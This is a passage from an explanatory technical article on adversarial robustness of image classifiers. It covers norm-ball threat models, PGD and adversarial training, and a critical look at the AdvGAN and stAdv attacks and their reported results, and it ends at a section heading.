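# Adversarial examples beyond norm bounds: generated and spatially transformed images, and what robustness claims cover

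## What does a norm-bounded robustness claim cover?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the highest-scoring one. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier return the wrong label. In 2013, Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, working in separate groups, described how to find such inputs by following a network's gradients (Goodfellow, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, 2018). Szegedy's group showed that changes too faint for a person to see were often enough to cause the error.

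Researchers have since published hundreds of defended classifiers, usually reporting accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of such models. The strongest entry for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6 percent of ordinary test images correctly, about six points below the best undefended model. It labels 75.28 percent correctly when an attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range. The 75.28 percent figure does not cover attackers who rotate the image slightly, tint it, or make a new one from scratch.

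### Describing the attacker

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for every defence to come with a threat model that specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires one particular wrong label. Goodfellow's example of a targeted attack is a person trying to get past a face-recognition system into a secure building, who needs the system to misidentify them as somebody with access.

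A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. Papers define a black-box attacker differently, so the definition needs checking in each one. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for an attacker who sees only the network's outputs. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses it more strictly, for an attacker with no knowledge of the classifier or its training data. The RobustBench figures assume a white-box attacker because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in security that a design should stay safe even after the opponent has learned how it works.

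Norms come in with the question of what the attacker may change. Write the original image as a list of numbers $x$, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the change as a list $\delta$ of the same length. The two usual measures of its size are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images. A norm ball is the set of all images within distance epsilon of the original, and a norm-bounded attacker may pick any image in it. The ball is one example of a perturbation set, which contains every altered version that a threat model allows.

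Robust accuracy is then the share of test images on which the classifier $f$ gives the correct label $y$ for every allowed change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\,\big].$$

The perturbation set $\Delta$ is part of the definition, so a robust accuracy without a stated set has no meaning. Robust accuracy is hard to compute because the definition covers every perturbation in $\Delta$. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that exact computation over norm balls is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, people run an attack and count the images on which it fails. This count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on some of those images.

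### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point close to it, and computes the gradient of the network's loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the answer worse. The attacker moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. For L-infinity one round is

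$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\Pi$ for the pulling back.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this search inside the training of the network itself. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

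The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch and updates the parameters on the attacked versions instead of the originals. This is adversarial training, and most of the strong entries on RobustBench build on it. In 2017 it gave 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box PGD attack. The training objective and the test use the same set $\Delta$, so the method optimises only for resistance to the changes that the evaluator will later try. Mądry and colleagues used the L-infinity ball and left fuller notions of visual similarity to future work.

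An evaluator can attack the finished model in two broad ways. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack that begins after the defence is complete and in which the attacker may do anything the threat model permits. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images against a substitute model and tries them on the real target. This often works. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, images were made to fool four networks at once, and a fifth network that was not used to make them classified at most 6 percent of them correctly. Transfer attacks also help test defences that spoil the gradient without moving the boundary between labels, because the attacker never needs the target's gradient.

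### Why researchers settled on norm balls

Evaluators use norm bounds mainly because they make it possible to label altered images automatically. To count an error, an evaluator has to know the correct answer for the altered image, and asking people about every image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow describes the norm ball as a way around this. If the change is small enough, the altered image is assumed to keep the original's label, so the test can run without human labelers. That assumption sometimes fails even inside the ball.

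Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that adversarial changes should be imperceptible. He wants epsilon to be as large as possible without changing the images' correct labels, so that the test covers as many images as it can. Much of the literature nevertheless justifies its bounds by what people can see. The two justifications call for different values of epsilon and different evidence.

Norm balls are also easier to optimise over than most other perturbation sets. After each gradient step, PGD projects the image back into the ball, and this projection has an exact formula for both usual norms, as Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The attacker clips each pixel to within epsilon of its original value for L-infinity, and scales down the whole perturbation if its norm exceeds epsilon for L2.

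Norm bounds also make papers comparable, at least on the surface. RobustBench tests every entry with the same attacks and fixes epsilon at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These values are somewhat arbitrary, and a model that leads at the official epsilon can fall behind at a slightly larger one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recomputed the ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 models over a range of L2 budgets and found that 17 of them moved by five places or more.

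Few researchers in the field ever thought the norm ball described real attackers. Goodfellow calls it a toy game, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats it as a threat model, not a full theory of which images look alike. Researchers hoped that a method good enough to win the toy game would also work well on many other problems. By 2018 Goodfellow was disappointed, reporting that the best results came from optimising the benchmark directly and that the defences did not carry over to changes outside the ball.

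There is still a weaker case for testing robustness within a norm ball. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and Carlini and colleagues think it almost certain that a model that fails inside the ball will also fail under more realistic threats. "Necessary" is a little strong, because a model might fail the norm test yet resist an attacker who can only rotate a camera and so cannot set individual pixels at will. The claim does hold when the realistic attacker can also make the small pixel changes, as someone who uploads image files can.

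### A stroke moved by one pixel

A small calculation shows what the ball leaves out. Take a black image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST set of handwritten digits, and draw a white vertical stroke on it, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Now move the stroke one pixel to the right. Twenty pixels go from white to black and their twenty neighbours go from black to white. Forty pixels have changed by 1 and the other 744 have not changed at all, so

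$$\|\delta\|_\infty = 1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{40} \approx 6.3.$$

The usual L-infinity budget on MNIST is 0.3. Moving a stroke can change a pixel by more than three times that much, although people would say that the original and altered pictures show the same thing. Xiao and colleagues use a one-pixel shift to argue that L2 has the same problem.

Raising every black pixel of the same image to 0.3 and lowering every white one to 0.7 makes the whole picture look washed out. Its L-infinity distance from the original is 0.3, which is within the budget, but its L2 distance is $\sqrt{784 \times 0.3^2} = 8.4$, which is larger than the shift's. The two norms therefore rank the two changes in opposite order, and the L-infinity ball contains the one that alters all 784 pixels.

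Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem, because no single epsilon admits the harmless shift and still excludes the change of digit. An L-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every image, and a radius of 0.5 is enough to turn any image plain grey. A large L2 ball can also include images from other classes. Goodfellow lists close pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, excluding 1s, and the closest pair in L2 is a 4 and a 9 that are 2.83 apart. A ball of radius 6.3 around that 4 would contain the 9, so the images in it could not all inherit the label 4.

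A norm-bounded claim covers some displacements, but only very small ones where the contrast is high. Sliding a sharp black-and-white stroke by a fraction $s$ of a pixel, with the usual blending of neighbouring pixels, changes each affected pixel by exactly $s$. A shift of 0.3 pixels therefore just fits within the MNIST budget. Under the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a sharp black-and-white edge can move by about 0.03 pixels.

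The calculation shows only that measuring robust accuracy inside the ball does not test the image with the moved stroke. A defended network may still classify that image correctly.

### Three things that "non-norm" can mean

Papers and summaries often label every attack that departs from PGD "non-norm" or "beyond L-p". These labels cover three distinct situations, which support different conclusions about a defence.

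Some attacks find adversarial images in a new way but stay within epsilon of the originals. AdvGAN, which trains a network to produce the perturbations, is one of these, since its published examples respect the usual bounds. If such an attack succeeds where earlier attacks failed, it can show that the reported robust accuracy was too high, because the robustness claim covers every image within epsilon of the originals.

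Reported robustness has fallen many times when models were tested with better attacks. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published models. A version that needs slightly more computation lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one, and 13 models lost more than ten points. One cause is that when a network's scores are very large, the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero, and PGD cannot use it to find adversarial examples. Croce and Hein divided the scores of one such network by a constant, which changes none of its answers, and PGD began to work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that nobody can automate such attacks. That was perhaps too pessimistic,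 because a year later *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that partly does so. For 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. Results also depend on which software library implements the attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored one well-known attack at 90.9 percent of the best known performance in one library and at 26 percent in another.

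This source of error now looks small for mainstream models. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own set of attacks, which was built differently, on 13 models they had not used to design it. At the standard L-infinity budget, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more than the new set. Under L2, the new set lowered it by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. Such close results don't prove that the measured accuracies are correct, and RobustBench, the source of many of these models, excludes types of defence that are hard to attack by standard means, such as randomised ones. Still, a claim that a new L-infinity attack halves the leading scores would deserve suspicion.

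An attacker can leave the norm ball through a bounded transformation, such as rotating the image by up to a set angle, displacing its pixels by up to a set distance, or shifting its colours within a stated range. stAdv, the attack of Xiao and colleagues, displaces pixels, but it penalises uneven movement and sets no hard limit. With a hard limit, the perturbation set is still well defined, and robust accuracy has the same definition as for a norm ball, with a different $\Delta$. The search is sometimes easier than in a norm ball. A rotation combined with a translation has only three parameters, so an evaluator can try a grid of values. This doesn't require gradients, so a defence gains nothing by hiding them.

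A successful attack outside the norm bound shows that the robustness claim is narrow, but it doesn't change the reported robust accuracy. A model with 75 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 keeps that figure however badly it does on rotated images. Carlini and colleagues say explicitly that results outside the stated threat model are useful research but do not break the defence, because the original claim did not cover them.

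Robustness under one norm may not carry over to another. On CIFAR-10, neither the L2 ball of radius 0.5 nor the L-infinity ball contains the other. The L2 ball lets the attacker change a single colour value by half its range, sixteen times the L-infinity limit, while the L-infinity ball contains changes with an L2 size of 1.7. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack on 1,000 images to test a network trained for L-infinity robustness. Its accuracy was 66.5 percent at the L-infinity budget and 64.2 percent at the L2 budget, so the protection carried over well. Under L1, which adds up the absolute changes and so favours large changes to a few pixels, the same network's accuracy was 9.1 percent. A reader could not have predicted either result from the L-infinity figure alone.

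*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that a classifier labels differently from people, with no reference to an original image. Norm-bounded adversarial examples also meet this definition if the perturbation doesn't change the label people give, so the category is strictly wider. It is also much harder to test, because there is no nearby original to supply the correct label. Song and colleagues had to pay five people to label each image and take the majority answer.

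Song and colleagues used generated images to fool classifiers that had certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change within a given norm ball alters the classifier's answer on a given image. They said that this did not break the defences. The proofs remain correct for the images and distances they cover, but the attack shows that the robustness claim is narrow. The number of successes, judged against people's labels, also depends on how the attacker generated the images, so it does not give a robust accuracy over a fixed set of images.

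Which of the three applies depends on where the images lie, whatever method produced them. A generative network can produce images inside the ball, and a displacement method may happen to do so if it moves edges only slightly. Measuring the distance between each altered image and its original, where one exists, shows whether the image is inside the ball.

What counts as a counterexample also depends on what the defender claimed. Carlini and colleagues recommend rotations, common image corruptions and random noise as tests for any defence whose designers present it as robust in general. A rotated image that fools the model is a counterexample to a claim that broad. If the designers name no threat model, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, depending on how generously one reads it.

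## How does AdvGAN work, and do its examples leave the norm ball?

AdvGAN is an attack in which one neural network slightly alters existing images to fool another, rather than making images from scratch. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced it in the same year as stAdv, and Chaowei Xiao is the first author of both papers.

### From generated images to generated perturbations

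A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives an image from either the training data or the generator and estimates whether it is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better distinguish real images from generated ones and updating the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. After many rounds, the generated images resemble the training data. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples.

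AdvGAN's generator $G$ takes an existing image $x$ and returns a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size. The attacker adds this to $x$ and passes the altered image $x+G(x)$ to two other networks. The discriminator $D$ compares it with unaltered images, and the target classifier $f$, whose parameters stay fixed, computes a score for every label. The attacker then uses the gradients from both networks to adjust the generator.

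### The three losses

Xiao and colleagues concentrate on targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses a wrong label $t$ in advance. They train the generator with three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_f(x+G(x),\, t),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

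The fooling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the classifier's loss for the label $t$, and it falls as the classifier's answer moves towards $t$. In the realism loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$, $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the image $x$ is unaltered. Training the discriminator raises this loss, and training the generator lowers it by making altered images harder to tell from originals. The hinge loss is zero when the perturbation's L2 norm is at most $c$, a threshold the attacker chooses, and grows with any excess over $c$.

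The full objective is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}},$$

which the generator's updates lower and the discriminator's updates raise. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much fooling is worth how much realism or size. A perturbation can therefore exceed $c$ if the gain in fooling outweighs the penalty.

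In the experiments, the fooling loss was the highest score among the other labels minus the score of $t$, with negative values set to zero. Once $t$ has the highest score, the loss is zero and training no longer pushes that image further toward $t$, which matters when the images are tested on a different network.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much each loss contributes on MNIST, with every perturbation held within 0.3. A generator trained with the fooling loss and a plain penalty on L2 size succeeded in 86.2 percent of attempts. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1 percent, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3 percent. The hinge helps because it penalizes nothing below $c$, while the plain penalty penalizes every change. The gain from the discriminator is more surprising, since requiring realistic images adds a constraint, which usually makes an attack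 harder. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their images succeed because they lie closer to real ones. The discriminator might also make training more stable, and one success rate per variant isn't enough to separate these explanations.

### Attacking with and without the parameters

Training the generator requires the target classifier's gradients, and so access to its parameters. Once trained, the generator turns each new image into an adversarial example in a single pass, without access to the classifier. Xiao and colleagues call this a semi-whitebox attack.

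AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds to produce 1,000 adversarial images, not counting the time to train its generator. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step of length epsilon, needed 0.06 seconds. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which searches separately for each image, needed more than three hours.

AdvGAN's speed helps people who need many adversarial images, and Xiao and colleagues propose using it for adversarial training. But the classifier changes with every update during that training, so the generator would need continual retraining too. Speed is less useful for evaluating a classifier, because PGD can spend hundreds of steps on one difficult image, while the generator makes a single attempt using a rule fitted to the whole training set.

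In the black-box experiments, the attacker knows neither the target's parameters nor its training data, but can submit images and read the outputs. In static distillation, the simpler method, the attacker submits ordinary images, trains a substitute network to reproduce the target's outputs on them, and then trains AdvGAN against the substitute. Because the substitute was trained to match the target only on ordinary images, the generator may find errors in the substitute that the target does not share.

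Dynamic distillation corrects the substitute as the attack proceeds. In each round, the attacker updates the generator and discriminator against the current substitute. The attacker then submits the altered images to the target and uses its answers to train the substitute on both the altered and the ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's success rate from 10.3 to 78.5 percent against a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and from 13.3 to 81.8 percent against a wider version of the same network.

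On MNIST, success rose from 30.7 to 93.4 percent against the network that Xiao and colleagues call Model A, but only from 87.3 to 94.0 percent against Model C. The substitute had the same architecture as Model C, which probably explains why static distillation already worked so well there.

AdvGAN's black-box attack with dynamic distillation is still a transfer attack, using a substitute model that improves through fresh queries. Xiao and colleagues' claim that it does not depend on transferability is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The paper does not report how many queries the attack uses, which an attacker who pays per query or has a query limit would need to know.

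### Where the altered images lie

None of the three losses keeps an image inside an L-infinity ball. The hinge loss measures the perturbation's L2 size, and a perturbation within an L2 limit can still exceed the L-infinity limit. For example, changing a single MNIST pixel by 0.9 gives an L2 size of only 0.9, but that change is three times the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3.

The bound comes from how Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments. They held AdvGAN and every attack they compared it with to an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, where colour values run from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues used the same limits for adversarial training. For larger, ImageNet-style photographs, the limit was 0.01, which is tighter than the 4/255 (about 0.016) that RobustBench now uses. Even so, AdvGAN made a standard ImageNet classifier return a randomly chosen wrong label for all 100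 photographs tested.

Xiao and colleagues also entered AdvGAN in a public MNIST contest, whose organisers ran a script on each submission to confirm that it followed the rules, including the limit of 0.3 per pixel. To distinguish their own unrestricted attack from AdvGAN, Song and colleagues describe AdvGAN's examples as "still based on small norm-bounded perturbations". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between generative attacks that obey a norm limit and those that do not.

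AdvGAN is therefore a new way to search the same L-infinity-bounded set of perturbations as earlier attacks. Without that bound, the same generator could make larger changes, but the published results would not cover that attack, and the original labels might no longer apply.

The main evidence that AdvGAN's images look realistic is a study with ImageNet-style photographs. Xiao and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 pairs, each an original and its altered version, for two seconds per pair. The workers then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. Fifty workers made 500 choices and picked the altered image 49.4 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. If the choices were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 45 and 54 percent.

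The study did not include images from any other attack with the same limit of 0.01. PGD images might have done equally well, so the result does not show that the discriminator was responsible. Pairwise comparisons also do not show which label people would give an image. On MNIST, where the limit is thirty times larger, Xiao and colleagues observe that the perturbation somewhat highlights the digit.

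### What the results against defences measure

The abstract of the AdvGAN paper reports higher success rates than other attacks against state-of-the-art defences. The experiment behind this claim assumed an attacker who does not know about the defence, which Xiao and colleagues call a weaker threat model. They made the adversarial images against an undefended network, then tested them on an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

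The AdvGAN paper tested three kinds of training: on FGSM images, on FGSM images made against several networks (ensemble training), and on images from an iterative attack, following Mądry and colleagues. Across the 15 combinations of five architectures and three defences, AdvGAN's success rates ranged from 5.6 to 29.47 percent, and it beat FGSM and the optimisation attack in 14. The results for iterative training, the strongest of the three defences, were as follows.

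| Defended network | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, Model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, Model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.47% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.75% |

Some of these successes may be images that the defended network would have misclassified without any attack. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images, and Xiao and colleagues do not report that accuracy for their defended networks or say whether they excluded images that those networks already misclassified.

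On MNIST, ordinary errors could account for only about one percentage point of AdvGAN's 5.6 to 18.7 percent. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) measured ordinary error rates of 0.8 to 1.0 percent on three defended MNIST networks of similar design.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary errors could account for most of the total. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained misclassified 12.7 percent of ordinary test images. When they attacked it with images made against an undefended copy, its error rose only to between 14.0 and 14.4 percent. Xiao and colleagues derived their Wide ResNet from the same design, and their figures for FGSM and the optimisation attack, 14.9 and 13.9 percent, are close to those. This suggests that their table includes ordinary errors. If so, roughly 12.7 of AdvGAN's 20.75 percentage points come from images the network misclassifies without any attack, and AdvGAN adds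 about 8.

This correction makes AdvGAN look weak in absolute terms but better relative to the other two attacks, which then added only one or two points each. But the comparison has another problem, because Xiao and colleagues set the optimisation attack to stop as soon as the wrong label has the highest score. An image that only just crosses the undefended network's boundary may still be classified correctly by a network with a slightly different boundary. AdvGAN's loss has the same cut-off, but its generator has to work for thousands of images at once and may push many of them further past the boundary than necessary, which could explain part of its lead.

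The black-box results for Model B are also odd. AdvGAN succeeded in 10.3 to 12.2 percent of attempts against the defended versions, but in only 5.8 to 7.2 percent when it had the undefended network's parameters. Knowing those parameters evidently helps little when the images have to fool a different network.

Wiyatno and colleagues instead criticise the experiment for using only FGSM images in adversarial training, but the third defence follows Mądry and colleagues in training on images from an iterative attack. The more serious limitation is that the attacker did not know the defence. An evaluator who relied on AdvGAN's images would have estimated the Wide ResNet's robust accuracy at about 79 percent, although PGD, run directly on the similar network of Mądry and colleagues, had already reduced accuracy to 46 percent.

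### The MNIST challenge

Xiao and colleagues also used AdvGAN to attack a defended network directly, which is better evidence of its strength. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited researchers to attack an adversarially trained network by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. They published one trained network and kept the parameters of another secret. AdvGAN, trained on the public network, reduced that network's accuracy to 88.93 percent, compared with 93.66 percent under PGD and 91.69 percent under the optimisation attack.

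The gap of almost five points over PGD depends heavily on how long PGD runs. Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy on their own MNIST network was 93.2 percent after one run of 40 steps, and 89.3 percent after 20 runs of 100 steps from different starting points. The networks may differ in their exact parameters, so the decimals are not comparable, but the longer PGD attack closes most of the gap with AdvGAN.

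On the secret network, AdvGAN took first place among black-box attacks. The "92.76% accuracy" reported in the paper's abstract is the network's accuracy under attack, so the network misclassified about 7 percent of AdvGAN's images. The next entry, which ran PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network, reduced accuracy to 93.54 percent, a difference of 78 images out of 10,000. AdvGAN's entry dates from 25 September 2017, and it has stayed first because the organisers stopped accepting black-box attacks on 15 October. Contestants knew the network's architecture and had the training code, which is more than the black-box attacker in the AdvGAN paper knows.

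The organisers then released the secret parameters and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. Their first entry, in November 2017, was PGD with 50 random restarts, which left 89.62 percent accuracy. A single run of the same attack had left 92.52 percent. Over the next four years researchers submitted a dozen stronger attacks. The best, from August 2021, left 88.00 percent, which meant errors on only 162 more test images than PGD with restarts had caused. Madry and colleagues closed the challenge in May 2022. AdvGAN's 88.93 percent does not appear on this leaderboard because it was measured on the public network.

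The original evaluation slightly overstated this defence's robustness, but neither AdvGAN nor the later attacks on the leaderboard showed that the network lacked real robustness inside the ball.

### Later attack generators

*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) gives the generator random noise and the features that one of the target network's late layers computes from the image, instead of the image itself. The generator outputs a complete altered image, and a penalty on the L2 distance keeps it close to the original. Against undefended networks, the success rate was only slightly higher than AdvGAN's, for example 97.2 percent versus 94.7 percent on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The attacker also needs part of the target network to compute features for each new image, which makes the method less convenient than AdvGAN.

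Against defended networks, Mangla and colleagues report success rates of 20.02 to 43.2 percent, compared with 12.6 to 29.47 percent for AdvGAN. They also made their images against undefended networks, as in the AdvGAN paper. Their table copies AdvGAN's figures with the labels for ensemble and iterative training swapped, so several comparisons are between results for different defences. For example, on the Wide ResNet with iterative training, they compare their 43.2 percent with 13.94 percent for AdvGAN, but the original figure is 20.75 percent. They define the attack with a maximum perturbation size but give no value for it in their experiments, so larger perturbations might explain some of the improvement.

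Recent work uses trained generators mainly for transfer attacks. According to *NAT* (2025), which trains generators to disrupt individual neurons, early generators such as GAP maximised the classifier's loss, while most later ones push the network's internal representation of the altered image away from that of the original. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews several that produce a perturbation of any size and then project it into the norm ball, much as PGD does after each step. One of them, CDTP, can train on paintings or cartoons and produce perturbations that fool classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Success varies with the training objective. GE-AdvGAN, a version of AdvGAN with edited gradients, does less well against vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

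The bound can also be built into the generator. *GENADA* (2026), an attack on time-series models, passes the generator's output through tanh, which returns values between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by epsilon. No input value can therefore change by more than epsilon. At test time the attacker replaces tanh with the sign function, so every value changes by exactly epsilon.

AT-GAN, an attack by Wang and colleagues, drops the bound around test images. First, an ordinary GAN is trained to generate images of a requested class from random numbers. The attacker then copies the generator and retrains the copy so that the target classifier mislabels its images. A penalty keeps each image close, in L2 distance, to the one the original generator produces from the same random numbers. Because that reference image is also artificial, the result need not lie near any test image. The earlier attack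 by Song and colleagues also starts from random numbers but runs a new search for each image, whereas AT-GAN produces 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds.

On four MNIST networks with iterative adversarial training, AT-GAN succeeded in 90.0 to 99.7 percent of attempts, and PGD in 5.9 to 81.1 percent. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that adversarial training does not guarantee robustness against such images. But PGD had to stay within the norm ball and AT-GAN did not, so the figures are not evidence that AT-GAN is a better search method. AT-GAN's success rate also depends on whether the generator drew the requested digit, because a classifier that answers 9 is correct if the requested 4 looks like a 9.

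## How can moving pixels fool a classifier?

Whereas AdvGAN changes the colours of pixels in place, stAdv moves the original picture's colours to slightly different places. Xiao and colleagues took the idea for stAdv from computer graphics, where an object's appearance depends on its lighting, material and geometry. Earlier attacks had mostly altered the first two and kept the geometry fixed.

### A displacement for every pixel

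A flow field gives each pixel of the new image a pair of numbers, $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$. To colour a pixel, the attacker moves $\Delta u$ columns across and $\Delta v$ rows down from its position, and copies the colour at that location in the original. Each displacement points from the new image back to the original, so every new pixel gets exactly one colour. Moving the original pixels forward would leave some places with two colours and others with none.

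Displacements are usually fractions, so most of these locations fall between pixels. stAdv then uses bilinear interpolation, an average of the four surrounding pixels in which nearer pixels count for more:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)} = \sum_{q\in N(u,v)} x^{(q)}\,\big(1-|u-u^{(q)}|\big)\big(1-|v-v^{(q)}|\big).$$

Here $(u,v)$ is the location in the original and $N(u,v)$ is the set of four pixels around it.

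If the attacker gives the pixel at column 10, row 5 the displacement $(0.3, -0.4)$, its new colour comes from column 10.3, row 4.6.

| Original pixel | Brightness | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 10, row 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.000 |
| Column 11, row 4 | 1.0 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.120 |
| Column 10, row 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.084 |
| Column 11, row 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.144 |

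The contributions add up to 0.348, so the pixel becomes brighter although the attacker has added nothing to it.

The attacker also needs to know how a small change in the flow field affects the new image. This is easy to calculate because the interpolation weights vary continuously with the displacement. Moving the location further right shifts weight from the left pixels to the right ones, and the brightness rises at a rate of $0.4\times(1.0-0.0)+0.6\times(0.8-0.2)=0.76$ per pixel of movement. The attacker multiplies this slope by the classifier's gradient at that pixel to see whether further movement would help. The slope jumps when the location crosses into a new group of four pixels, but in practice software uses the slope on one side.

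The formula also limits what the attack can do. In a patch of even colour, all four neighbours are equal, so displacement changes nothing there, and the attack can only make use of edges and texture. A new pixel can't be brighter than the brightest of its four neighbours or darker than the darkest, which is why stAdv rarely leaves the speckled noise that other attacks leave on plain backgrounds. It can still blur sharp edges, because a fractional displacement blends their two sides.

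### The losses and the search

Xiao and colleagues look for the flow field $f$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x,f) + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(f).$$

The fooling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the one from the AdvGAN experiments, which stops at zero once the attacker's chosen label leads. The second term compares the displacement of each pixel $p$ with those of its neighbours $q$:

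$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(f)=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u^{(p)}-\Delta u^{(q)})^2+(\Delta v^{(p)}-\Delta v^{(q)})^2}.$$

If one pixel has the displacement $(0.3, 0.4)$ and its neighbour stays still, the pair adds 0.5 to the penalty. Two neighbours that move together add nothing. The penalty, a form of total variation, therefore measures how unevenly pixels move, regardless of how far they move. Sliding the whole picture five pixels to the left adds nothing, while moving one part of it adds an amount that depends on the length of that part's outline. Gentle bending does not especially reduce the penalty either. Along a row of pixels, a displacement that grows from 0 to 1 adds the same amount in one jump as in ten small steps.

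Xiao and colleagues set the weight $\tau$ to 0.05 in their main experiments. For a further set of examples, they tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 to find successful images with as little deformation as possible. They searched for the images with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves and so how far to step. A line search shortens any step that fails to lower the loss enough. For one MNIST digit, the optimiser adjusts 1,568 numbers, two for each of 784 pixels.

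The objective sets no hard limit on distortion, so the attack can distort an image heavily if that is needed to fool the network. Its success rate therefore can't be converted into a robust accuracy. Later researchers capped how far pixels can move, and both the Elastic attack in newer benchmarks and the certificates for flow fields rely on such a cap.

### How far the pixels move

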